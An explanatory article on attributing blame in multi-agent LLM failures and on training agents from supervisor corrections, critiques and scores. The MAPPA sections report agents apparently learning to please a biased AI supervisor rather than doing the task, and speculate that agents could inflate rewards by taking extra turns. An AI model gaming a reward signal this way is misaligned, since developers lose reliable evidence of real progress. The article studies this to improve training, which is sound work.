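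AgenTracer also tested whether its model's diagnoses help a working system. The system received the model's written reasoning before each new attempt, for three rounds. Performance improved by 4.8 percent for a system called OWL on general assistant tasks and by as much as 14.2 percent for another, MaAS, on mathematics. An older feedback method running on GPT-4.1 lowered MaAS's accuracy on assistant tasks by 5.5 percent over the same number of rounds, so the content of the feedback evidently matters. But the comparison does not include systems that tried again without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

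### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used only planted errors, which let them build a much larger dataset of 9,533 failed runs. They started with tasks that teams of GPT-4o-mini agents had solved. Another model then changed what an agent read or wrote, for example by adding an infinite loop to a program or a plausible mistake to a calculation. The researchers kept the runs that failed as a result.

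The label lists every agent that received a planted error. If one planted error was fatal and another harmless, both agents still count as responsible.

The errors belong to 14 types that other researchers had identified in more than 150 natural failures, so the types are realistic. The wording of the errors may not be, because a model told to skip a check may write quite differently from one that skips it by mistake.

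Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the dataset and measured its F1 score for naming the agents at fault. F1 is high only if the model names most of those agents and few others. The score rose from 35.8 to 76.5 on new runs with planted errors, but only from 49.9 to 51.1 on the natural failures in Who&When.

Further training kept raising the score on planted errors, but the score on Who&When fell after two passes through the data. Kong and colleagues suspect that the model had started to learn the "stylistic patterns" of the synthetic runs. They used the Who&When results to decide when to stop training, so even the gain of 1.2 points is slightly inflated.

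In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model scored only 41.0 on planted errors. They also built AFANet, a graph network with 65,000 weights, to test whether the task needs a large language model. AFANet represents each message as a point linked to the messages just before and after it and to others from the same agent. Its inputs for each message include measurements, such as how much the vocabulary differs from that of the previous message, and a numerical summary of the meaning from a small text encoder.

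| Model | F1 for agents, planted errors | F1 for agents, Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuned on planted errors | 76.5 | 51.1 |
| The same, repeated by Li, Bei and colleagues | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| Trained on planted errors by reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| AFANet | 74.2 | 37.9 |

AFANet trained in 1.1 hours and, after some data preparation, analysed the planted-error test set in about a second, compared with six minutes for the 14B model. It nearly matched the best result on planted errors, but on natural failures it did worse than the 14B model did without any training. Removing all the links between messages lowered AFANet's score on planted errors only to 71.3, so it relied little on how the messages were connected. This agrees with the earlier finding that a word counter could detect planted errors in a text-based game.

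Training on planted errors partly teaches a model to recognise how those errors are written. Reinforcement learning seems to have this problem less than fine-tuning does, since it produced the largest gain on Who&When, though that gain was under 5 points.

### Why luck can pass for a cause

Replays of natural failures avoid the problem of style, but they have to deal with randomness. Shah's Causal Agent Replay restores everything the agent had read at a given step, draws a new decision from the same model instead of asking a stronger one for a correction, and lets the run continue. It does this many times and measures how much the share of failures changes.

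Results from re-running a step are hard to interpret because every later agent also decides again. Suppose the planner in the coin pipeline chooses the greedy method 70 percent of the time, while the retrieval agent and the coder never make mistakes. If we redo the retrieval step of a failed run, 30 percent of the new runs succeed because the planner chooses a method again. Redoing the planning step also fixes 30 percent. Redoing only the coding step fixes none, since the coder still has the greedy plan.

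The retrieval step looks exactly as important as the planning step, though it had nothing to do with the failure. Shah's rule of blaming the latest step with a measurable effect correctly identifies the planning step here. The rule also works in simulated runs with known causes, the only runs on which Shah tested the method's accuracy.

A more serious drawback for training is that resampling misses mistakes the model makes every time. If the planner always chooses the greedy method, redoing that step never fixes the run, so no step appears to matter. These are the mistakes developers most need to correct. Finding them requires a better action from another source, such as DeepSeek-R1 in AgenTracer.

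Corrected runs also need to be compared with re-runs of the original plan. Suppose we re-run the coder ten times with the original greedy plan, and it ignores the plan and passes twice. With a corrected plan, it passes seven times out of ten. The apparent improvement is 50 percentage points, but ten runs of each plan are too few to be confident in it. If the plan made no difference, we would still see a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 6 to 51 percent with the original plan and 40 to 89 percent with the corrected one.

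With twice as many runs and the same proportions, 4 of 20 and 14 of 20, the probability of such a gap arising by chance falls to about 0.4 percent. If the true rates are 20 and 70 percent, we need about 15 to 20 replays of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. For a smaller improvement, from 20 to 40 percent, we need 80 to 90 replays of each.

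Testing many steps makes false alarms more likely. If we test ten harmless steps at the 5 percent threshold, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will seem to matter.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often runs recover by themselves. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and handling product recalls. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers re-run the rest of the run five times with that action and five times with the agent's original action, then subtract the original action's success rate from the replacement's.

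Of the failed runs restarted at random steps with the original action unchanged, 27.7 percent succeeded. This is surprisingly high, because the runs had failed consistently when the agents started from scratch. Without this comparison, anyone testing a correction could easily have credited it with such a recovery. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most of the 13 models, by 51 percentage points, but 62 failed runs were too few to establish that any model was better than another.

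In one of these runs, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail. Seven models rewrote the e-mail, and all five re-runs then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund in the step before. None of its five re-runs succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

A model that usually blames the same step as other models may not be the best at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87 percent of cases, more often than any other model, but came eighth in repairs. Canale and Soulis also point out that a repair can succeed at a step other than the earliest cause. A developer who only wants training examples can accept that, as long as the repaired agent learns something that will help in other runs.

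### Testing a diagnosis with DoVer

Testing one suspected mistake takes less work than searching every step. DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to read the log, divide it wherever the agents made a new plan, and suggest a possible mistake in each part. GPT-4o then rewrites the plan or one of the Orchestrator's instructions, and the system restarts from that point three times.

A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer succeed and the agents carried out the change in at least two runs without getting much closer to the goal. In one refuted case, GPT-4o concluded that the web-browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open it again didn't help. A supervisor that only reads logs could have left that false diagnosis in the training data.

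Ma and colleagues tested 234 diagnoses on general assistant tasks. They validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't followed the new instruction. Between 18 and 28 percent of the individual re-runs succeeded, depending on the set of tasks. A different team of agents succeeded in 49 percent of re-runs on mathematics problems.

Some of these successes may be luck, because the researchers did not re-run the same steps with the original instructions. If 28 percent of unchanged re-runs would succeed, as in ReplayRCA, at least two out of three would succeed 19 percent of the time, which is close to the 21 percent of diagnoses that DoVer validated. But recovery rates vary a lot. Canale and Soulis cite another dataset in which unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9 percent of failures, and at that rate only 1.4 percent of diagnoses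 would be validated by luck. Two methods that criticised the final answer repaired none of 26 failed tasks, but neither restarted the run from the middle, so their results don't rule out luck.

### Checking a diagnosis without re-running

In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) also try to get the benefits of testing from the log alone. They start with a list of statements about what could have gone wrong, such as that an agent departed from the task requirements. For each statement, a model decides whether the full log supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model names the agents responsible only if the log supports the statement.

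This helped models identify the type of error, but not always the agent. On the planted errors in Aegis, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for agents rose from 41 to 54. On Who&When, it fell from 53 to 49, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 56 to 43. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be less conservative in its predictions. That would lower scores on Who&When, where only one agent per run counts as correct. In training, it would lead to unnecessary corrections.

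ErrorProbe, described by Li, Yilmaz and colleagues in *Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gathers some new evidence without repeating the whole run. It works back from the visible failure and discards parts of the log that didn't contribute to it. One agent proposes explanations, a second has to support each one by running code or checking a specific condition, and a third rejects those without evidence. The system saves an error pattern for later use only if it reproduced the error.

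With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full system found the right step in 60 percent of the short Who&When logs, compared with 41 percent when the model only read the log. On long logs, accuracy rose from 14 to 29 percent. The gains for naming the agent were smaller, from 56 to 60 percent on short logs and from 43 to 50 percent on long ones.

This approach suits a coding pipeline well because a supervisor can test a plan on a small example, as with the coins, without re-running any agents. The supervisor still has to find an example that exposes the flaw.

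### What replays cost, and where they are impossible

Finding the decisive error in a long log by replay takes a lot of computation. Suppose a run has 30 steps and the decisive error is at step 20. AgenTracer's procedure corrects each of the first 20 steps in turn and re-runs the steps that follow, for a total of 390 steps, or 13 times the length of the original run. With ten replays of each correction, the total is 130 times the length of the original run, not counting any comparison runs. Developers who train an attributor do this replay work once, and the trained model then reads each new log a single time.

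In a short pipeline, thorough testing is practical for a sample. Re-running the retrieval agent takes three calls, because the planner and coder must run again after it. Re-running the planner takes two calls and re-running the coder takes one, so testing all three agents once takes six. Repeating this twenty times with the supervisor's suggestions and twenty times without them takes 240 calls, or about 480,000 tokens, compared with MapCoder's usual 19 calls per problem.

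Replaying every failure wouldn't be worth the extra runs, but a developer could replay 50 to estimate how often the supervisor is right. The repeats without suggestions would also provide a control, which MapCoder-Lite lacked. But replays can't show which agent was at fault if the suggestion contains the whole solution, as it did in the team problem.

Some runs can't be replayed. Once an agent has refunded a customer or sent an e-mail, restarting from an earlier step doesn't undo that, and the new run may do it again. Live websites cause a milder problem, because a page may have changed since the first run.

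Replay is difficult when real tools have lasting effects. Shah leaves such tools out of scope, and Canale and Soulis simulate refunds and e-mails. Replay also requires a saved copy of the system's state at each step. The published Who&When logs contain only messages, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failures before they could test DoVer. A program in a sealed test environment avoids these difficulties, which is one reason coding is a convenient place to try supervisor models.

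When an action can't be undone, a supervisor can still review it before it takes effect. Canale and Soulis tested this by showing models each irreversible action in advance and letting them replace one action per run. The models didn't know whether the run would fail. On the same failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 31 points when it intervened live. It often stepped in early to make the agent read another document, and the agent could then make the same mistake anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate by 47 points afterwards and 46 points live.

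## Should the student learn from the correction or from the critique?

After a successful repair, a developer can train on the agent's corrected output, the supervisor's explanation of the mistake, or both. MapCoder-Lite keeps only the corrected output. For the greedy coin plan, it would store the problem as the input and the sound plan as the output. A developer could instead add the greedy plan to the input, labeled as a mistake, and train the planner to write the explanation followed by the sound plan.

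In a direct comparison from October 2026, agents that learned to write the explanation did better than agents that learned only the correction. The agents in that comparison worked alone, and the evidence from teams comes from methods that discard the feedback.

### Storing only the repaired answer

*SiriuS* (Zhao, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) trained small teams of agents to answer science questions. In the physics team, one agent explains the relevant principles, another does the mathematics, and a third gives the final answer. If the answer is right, the system stores each agent's output as a training example for that agent, although nobody knows which outputs helped produce the answer.

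If the answer is wrong, the system tries to repair one agent's output at a time. To repair the physicist's response, another model writes feedback based on the question, the response and the right answer. The physicist then tries again with this feedback. A model rewrites the new response so that it has "no traces of mistakes or corrections", since the student might otherwise learn to refer to feedback it won't have later. The remaining agents continue from the new response. If they reach the right answer, the system stores the new outputs of the physicist and of every agent after it.

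SiriuS goes through the agents in turn instead of identifying which one was at fault. This avoids blaming the wrong agent, but it takes more runs and may replace work that was already sound.

| Accuracy | Physics (107 questions) | Chemistry (65) | PubMedQA (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, single agent | 24.3% | 38.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, untrained team | 30.8% | 50.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SiriuS | 33.6% | 56.9% | 74.2% |
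| GPT-4o mini, single agent | 39.3% | 41.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained team | 42.1% | 49.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, SiriuS | 46.7% | 60.0% | 73.4% |

The paper's main result is a relative improvement of 2.86 to 21.88 percent over the best competing method. The physics and chemistry test sets are small. The low end is 36 correct answers instead of 35 in physics, and the high end is 39 instead of 32 in chemistry.

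Zhao and colleagues measured what the repair step contributed by leaving it out, so the agents learned only from runs that had succeeded without help. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, accuracy was higher with the repair step, at 74.2 percent versus 73.4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 73.4 percent versus 72.2 with GPT-4o mini. These gains amount to 4 and 6 more right answers out of 500, and either could easily be due to chance.

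But PubMedQA was a poor dataset for detecting an effect. Repaired runs added only about 13 percent to its training data, compared with 39 to 158 percent in physics and chemistry, where the researchers didn't run this test. Its answers are also just yes, no or maybe, so when the feedback comes from a model that knows the answer, a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent's reasoning has improved.

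Giving each role its own fine-tuned model mattered at least as much as the repairs. On PubMedQA, separate models for the two roles scored 74.2 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 73.4 percent with GPT-4o mini, while a single model trained on the data for both roles scored 70.4 and 72.0 percent.

### Training on the critique as well

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, propose Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning, or CAFT. The student attempts each training task 16 times. The supervisor, Gemma 4 31B, then marks every step as right or wrong, and for each wrong step it writes a critique and the action that the student should have taken. Let *h* be everything the student had read and done before the step, and *a* its action. The training examples are

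right step: input = *h*; output = *a*

wrong step: input = *h* + *a* + notice; output = critique + corrected action

The notice labels the student's last action a mistake and prompts the student to explain the mistake and give a better action. Suppose the student is an airline agent that cancels a booking without asking the customer to confirm. The cancellation stays in the input, and the student learns to write that it cancelled too early and then to ask the customer to confirm.

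Right steps get a tenth of the weight of wrong ones in training, but they preserve the student's ordinary behaviour. Without them, one model's success rate fell from 60.3 to 53.2 percent.

After training, the agent has no supervisor and receives no notices that it has made a mistake. Learning to explain mistakes therefore helps only if it also changes what the agent does without those notices. Zeng and colleagues tested whether it does on 60 customer service tasks from τ²-Bench, in which agents must follow an airline's or a shop's written rules, and on 100 requests from WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows success rates in percent.

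| Task and student | Untrained | Critique and action | Critique only | Corrected action only | The same, with the mistake in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 35.9 | 37.0 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
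| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 57.9 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 31.6 | 37.1 |

Training on both the critique and the corrected action beat training on the corrected action alone in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 points. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, the average is 5.6. Four of the gains are under 4 points, and on tests this small, any one of those could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all eight gains, though, even if the comparisons aren't fully independent because they share test tasks and a supervisor.

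Most of the benefit comes from the critique. Keeping the mistake in the input adds 1.3 points on average, and including the critique adds another 7.1. In every comparison, students that learned only to write critiques of their wrong steps beat students that learned only the corrected actions, even though the first group had never practised the right action at those steps.

One possible reason is that a critique states a rule that also applies to other tasks. A student that learns only to ask the airline customer a question has to infer why cancelling was wrong. Zeng and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

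Critiques also give the student more text to learn from, which could account for some of the gain. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) tested this in mathematics by training a 7B model on 50,000 of GPT-4o's critiques of existing answers, many of which were wrong. The model averaged 57.1 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4 percent after training on GPT-4o's own answers. It still scored 55.2 percent when the critiques were about as long as ordinary answers.

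Gemma 4 31B also acted as its own supervisor in the CAFT experiments, and its success rate rose by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. Corrected actions alone produced gains of 1.6 and 6.5 points. The model could read the reference solution when it acted as supervisor, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve by criticising itself unaided. When Wang and colleagues had their model critique and revise its answers at run time, it did worse than when it simply answered.

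A stronger critic may also help. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques solved 40 percent of the problems in a 30-problem mathematics contest after one revision, while a model trained on its own critiques solved 33 percent, a difference of two problems.

### Why not copy the stronger model's runs?

Corrections and critiques both begin with the student's own attempts. Distillation is simpler, because the student copies the stronger model's successful runs. On WebShop, Gemma 4 31B bought a suitable product 53 percent of the time, but the three smaller students that copied it succeeded only 15 to 19 percent of the time, less than before training. When they failed, they typically kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns.

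*Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) had reported a similar problem in the same store. After training on demonstrations, the student kept looking through pages of results even after it had found a good product. Corrections of its own runs taught it when to go back and when to buy, and its score rose from 29.4 to 61.8.

A copied run shows what to do only in situations that the stronger model reaches. When the student makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation that the stronger model would have avoided, with no example to follow, and one mistake leads to more. Suppose the student errs with probability *ε* at each step of the situations it has learned from, and in the worst case gets every later step wrong. Over a run of *H* steps, the expected number of extra mistakes is then at most

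*ε* × *H*(*H* − 1) / 2

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit of *ε* × *H* on the number of mistakes made by a student that learns from corrections of the first error in its own runs, where *ε* is the error rate per step and *H* is the number of steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 2 percent, this limit is 0.4 mistakes, compared with 3.8 for a student that imitates the teacher's runs. The comparison somewhat favors the correction method, because its *ε* refers to the situations that the student itself gets into, where a low error rate may be harder to achieve.

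In one set of experiments, a 72B supervisor replaced the earliest wrong step of a 7B student's failed run, and the student continued from there. The run became training data if the student then succeeded. Students trained this way averaged 46.1 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.0 for students that copied the supervisor's runs on the same number of tasks.

In the cleanest test, from *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot learned to retrieve objects from clutter. With the same number of labels, it succeeded 87.8 percent of the time when the labels covered situations from its own attempts and 66.7 percent when they covered situations from an expert's attempts. Using four times as many labels from the expert's attempts raised the success rate only to 78.8 percent.

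A compromise is to let both models act in the same run. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly picks the student or the stronger model to act at each turn, and gives the student a larger share of the turns as training proceeds. The student always learns the stronger model's action, even when the student acted. An 8B coding agent trained this way resolved 29.8 percent of its test problems, compared with 23.4 percent after copying complete runs.

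Copying is sometimes better, though. On τ²-Bench it beat CAFT by 3.8 and 1.7 points for the two small Gemma models, but was 7 points worse for Nemotron. An equal mixture of copied runs and CAFT data gave the best results for both small Gemma models, but was worse than CAFT alone for Nemotron. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that adding good example answers to the critiques lowered the average from 57.1 to 54.8 percent. A developer would have to test the mixture on each model.

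The choice of data can also affect later reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-Bench starting from an untrained Nemotron, a version trained with CAFT, and a version trained to copy Gemma's runs. The CAFT version finished about 5 points ahead of the other two on held-out tasks and matched the untrained model's best result after about 60 steps. The version that copied Gemma's runs earned more reward than the untrained model on the training tasks but did no better on the held-out ones. The experiment covered one model and one benchmark, so the advantage may not be general.

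### What the supervisor has to know

In the CAFT experiments, the supervisor had privileged information, including the reference actions and the grading criteria. On τ²-Bench, removing this information lowered the success rates of the three smaller students by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the supervisor's detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake with a bare question lowered them by only 2.7 points. Both small Gemma models did worse with critiques from the uninformed supervisor than with corrected actions alone from the informed one.

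SiriuS includes a test in which no agent is given the correct answer. One agent answers a PubMedQA question, a judge decides whether the answer is right, and a critic advises the first agent on how to revise any answer the judge rejects. The judge can err by approving a wrong answer or by sending a right one back for revision. GPT-3.5 Turbo was especially prone to rejecting right answers.

With GPT-4o mini, training raised accuracy after revision from 58.2 to 66.8 percent. Replacing the trained judge with the untrained one lowered it to 59.4 percent, while doing the same with the critic lowered it only to 64.2 percent, so recognising mistakes mattered more than explaining them. The fully trained team still did no better than a single untrained GPT-4o mini agent, which scored 67.4 percent in the main experiment, though the prompts may have differed.

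A judge that doesn't know the correct answer can still be useful if developers train only on the runs it rates highest. *Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a 34B model to rate runs by smaller agents that used software tools. Human reviewers agreed with 35 of the 50 approvals they checked. Each training round used only the top tenth of runs, and a 6B agent eventually scored 47.5 percent, above the 34B model's 43.2 percent.

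A supervisor can also reveal too much. Choudhury and Sodhi tested this in a text game about household tasks, where the supervisor knows the location of every object. They wrote five versions of its instructions, each telling it to use more of this knowledge than the last. After one round of training, the student succeeded in 73 percent of games when the supervisor was told to use the least knowledge, 91 percent with the middle version, and 5 percent when it was told to use the most.

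If the supervisor writes that the phone is on desk 1, the student learns to act on a fact it won't have in the next game. Advice to search desks first, because people often leave phones there, works in other games too. With this kind of advice, an 8B model reached 91.8 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-4o playing without the hidden information. The 8B model reached the same score when it supervised itself, so in this game the hidden information mattered more than the supervisor's strength.

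To guard against such leaks, the CAFT instructions for WebShop forbid the supervisor from mentioning a "target" product and require it to justify each critique from what the student can see on the screen.

### Choosing between the designs

A developer with good tests and an unreliable supervisor should probably keep only the corrected output. MapCoder-Lite runs each repaired program before storing it, and a false explanation does no lasting harm if the program and plan are sound. CAFT neither carries out the corrected action nor checks the critique, so errors in either can enter the training data.

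Critiques are more attractive when the work follows written rules, the same kinds of mistake recur, and the supervisor has a reference solution. CAFT also needs only the record of a run, so it suits tasks that developers can't safely repeat, such as refunding a customer. When developers can re-run a task, they could combine the designs by keeping a critique only if its correction leads to success. This would remove many bad corrections, though some false critiques would remain.

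Training on critiques has not been shown to help teams of agents, because it has not been tested on them. Zeng and colleagues trained single agents, and each critique was about the agent's own last action. In a pipeline, the supervisor also has to identify which agent made the mistake. If it blamed the coder for the greedy coin plan, the coder would learn a false explanation as well as an unnecessary change.

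The planner's input never includes the program or the failed test, so a critique that mentions them would describe things the planner can't access, like the phone on desk 1. The supervisor would have to explain the flaw using only the problem and the plan, for example by working through the payment of 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4. Small models might also start adding explanations to outputs that must follow a fixed layout, although CAFT asks for explanations only after a notice.

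A fair test would be to take the repaired runs from a pipeline such as MapCoder-Lite and train two versions of each agent, one on the corrected outputs alone and the other on both the corrected outputs and the critiques. Comparing the two pipelines on new problems would show whether the benefit of training on critiques extends to teams of agents.

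## Can the supervisor's scores serve as rewards?

A supervisor can also score each action, and the score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct RLAIF used a model's ratings of single answers this way, and researchers have since applied the idea to agents' individual actions. Such scores can help, especially in long runs, but agents may learn to get high scores without producing better results.

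### Scoring every action

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) train teams of agents with a method called MAPPA. All the agents start from the same small model, but each has its own weights. After an action, the supervisor, which they call a coach, reads the agent's role, input, output and any results or error messages from its tools, then gives the action a process reward from 0 to 10. It sees the right answer or measurements of the team's predictions only when it scores the last agent. The supervisor explains its scores in writing, but training uses only the numbers.

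One of the two teams in the study builds prediction models from tables of data. The Data Engineer cleans the data and saves training and test files, the Modeler trains a predictor, and the Analyst applies it to the test file. Suppose the Data Engineer doesn't save the test file. The Analyst crashes when it tries to load the file, even though it made no mistake. With one score for the whole run, all three agents would get the same penalty.

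MAPPA's supervisor can check which files each agent saved. In an example on the project's page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, the supervisor gives the Data Engineer 3 points, the Modeler 8 and the Analyst 6. This is an easy case because a missing file, unlike an unsound plan, leaves a clear record.

The supervisor's instructions don't fully match the example. Under them, the supervisor should blame the Data Engineer for a missing test file, but it should also give 2 to 3 points to code that "crashed due to upstream failures". A supervisor that followed this scoring guide could give the blameless Analyst as low a score as the Data Engineer.

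Scoring actions separately lets agents learn from failed runs, but it can reward reasoning that only looks careful. In one published example, an agent working on a geometry problem had the right idea but added a false assumption. When it noticed the mistake, it dropped the whole idea and got stuck. The supervisor gave it 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and praised the self-correction.

### From scores to training

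MAPPA rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and computes

reward = score − 0.01 × *D*

advantage of an action = its reward + the rewards of the actions after it

*D* measures how far the agent's word choices have moved from those of the original model, so subtracting it discourages large changes. The procedure then subtracts the average advantage across all agents and tasks in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Actions with a positive final value become more likely.

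The effect on an early agent depends on whose later actions the sum includes. It almost certainly includes only the agent's own. The main text describes "propagating downstream rewards to earlier actions", which could include other agents' actions, but the appendix places the sum "within each agent's trajectory", and the training software sends each agent only its own actions. REINFORCE++, the algorithm that MAPPA builds on, also keeps its sum within a single response (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

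The table shows both readings for the missing file, assuming that each agent takes one action and that these three actions are the whole batch. It omits *D*.

| Agent | Score | Sum over own actions | Normalised | Sum including later agents | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.30 | 1.7 | +1.01 |
| Modeler | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.14 | 1.4 | +0.36 |
| Analyst | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.16 | 0.6 | −1.36 |

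If each agent's sum covers only its own actions, training discourages what the Data Engineer did. If the sum also included later agents' actions, the Data Engineer would get the largest reward of the three even though it caused the failure, and the Analyst would get a penalty because it acted last.

A milder version of this problem remains within each agent. The Data Engineer can take up to three turns. If its three turns score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, the poor first turn has an advantage of 1.9 before normalising, while a single turn with a perfect score has only 1.0. Scores are never negative, so each extra turn adds to the advantage of the turns before it, and agents may learn to take more turns than they need.

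### How much did the agents improve?

The other team solves contest math problems. One agent drafts a solution, a second checks it with Python code, and a third gives the answer. Li and colleagues trained the team on 512 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with Gemini 2.5 Flash as supervisor. They tested it on newer AIME problems and on problems from the easier AMC contest.

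| Test | Model | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| AMC (32 problems) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| AMC | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Data science (6 tasks) | Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 66.7% |

Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues report the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that did best on the test itself. This makes the data science result especially weak. The team attempted six tasks four times each and succeeded in 16 of the 24 attempts instead of 12. If every attempt had an even chance of success, about 8 percent of such evaluations would produce 16 or more successes by luck, and the researchers evaluated 42 checkpoints.

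The mathematics results rest on more attempts. Qwen3-4B solved AIME problems in 80 of 120 attempts instead of 59, a gain that is harder to attribute to luck. But the researchers didn't train a comparison team on final results alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from scoring each action and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

The supervisor was fairly cheap to use. A mathematics run made roughly 3,000 to 10,000 calls to it, at an estimated cost of $50 to $150, and took 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 graphics cards.

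### The supervisor's preference for regression

Some of the data science tasks were classification, such as predicting whether a patient will have a stroke. The others were regression, or predicting a quantity such as a price. After 11 passes through the training data, the success rate had risen from 43.8 to 56.2 percent on classification and from 62.5 to 87.5 percent on regression. After 21 passes, classification was back at 43.8 percent, while regression held at 87.5 percent and its predictions had become more accurate.

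Li and colleagues found that the supervisor had rated regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than classification work. For the Data Engineer, the gap grew from 1.15 to 1.67 points during training. A post about the project, *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, attributes this to the agents having "optimized for the coach, not the task".

The supervisor couldn't have detected this preference, because it gave each score in a separate call with no access to earlier ones. A 7 for one regression action and a 6 for one classification action can both look reasonable, and the preference shows up only in averages over many scores.

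This explanation is still a hypothesis. The fall in classification is only two fewer successes in 16 attempts. Regression runs also succeeded more often from the start, so they may have deserved some of their higher scores. Since agents can't choose their tasks, a fixed bonus for regression would add noise to training but wouldn't, on average, favour one action over another within a task. The supervisor might also have preferred regression-style methods on classification tasks, but nobody has tested this.

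The supervisor's instructions may have contributed to the preference, although the project page says "we didn't program" it. The instructions cap the Analyst's score according to the quality of its predictions. For classification, the cap depends on ROC-AUC. Random guessing gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5, which limits the Analyst to 3 points. For regression, the cap depends on the typical error as a share of the range of values. If the values are evenly spread, always predicting the average gives an error of 29 percent, and the Analyst can still get 6 points. The Analyst did have the largest gap before training, at 1.8 points, but the caps don't apply to the other two agents, so they can't explain the whole preference.

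Li and colleagues propose a supervisor that can look up its own past scores and the team's progress, and *Agent-as-a-Coach* describes one with a memory and running statistics. In early experiments, performance on one of the two kinds of task rose as performance on the other fell. The supervisor evidently responded to the imbalance, but the agents did not learn to consistently do both well.

Li and colleagues also propose working backwards from the final result, giving each agent credit or blame only for what later agents' actions don't explain. They have not tested this. Their other suggestions are to combine supervisors from different companies and to monitor simple behaviour, such as response length.

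A simpler remedy would be to compare each score with the average for the same kind of task. If regression actions average 7 points and classification actions 6, a score of 6.5 would count against a regression action and in favour of a classification action. One version of Hu and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the average over several attempts at the same task, which would cancel any fixed bonus.

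### Rewards without a supervisor

Developers can avoid a supervisor's preferences altogether by using only final results. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) train a generator that drafts an answer, a verifier that criticises it, and a refiner that writes the final version. For each question they sample three drafts, three critiques of each draft and three final answers for each critique. A program compares the resulting 27 final answers with the answer key. The value of a critique is the share of its three final answers that are right, and the value of a draft is the average value of its critiques.

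We can apply this to the coin problem with a planner, a coder and a debugger, and two samples at each stage.

| Plan | Program | Its two debugged versions | Program's value | Plan's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coin first | A | Fail, fail | 0 | 0.25 |
| Largest coin first | B | Pass, fail | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Smaller amounts first | C | Pass, pass | 1 | 0.75 |
| Smaller amounts first | D | Pass, fail | 0.5 | 0.75 |

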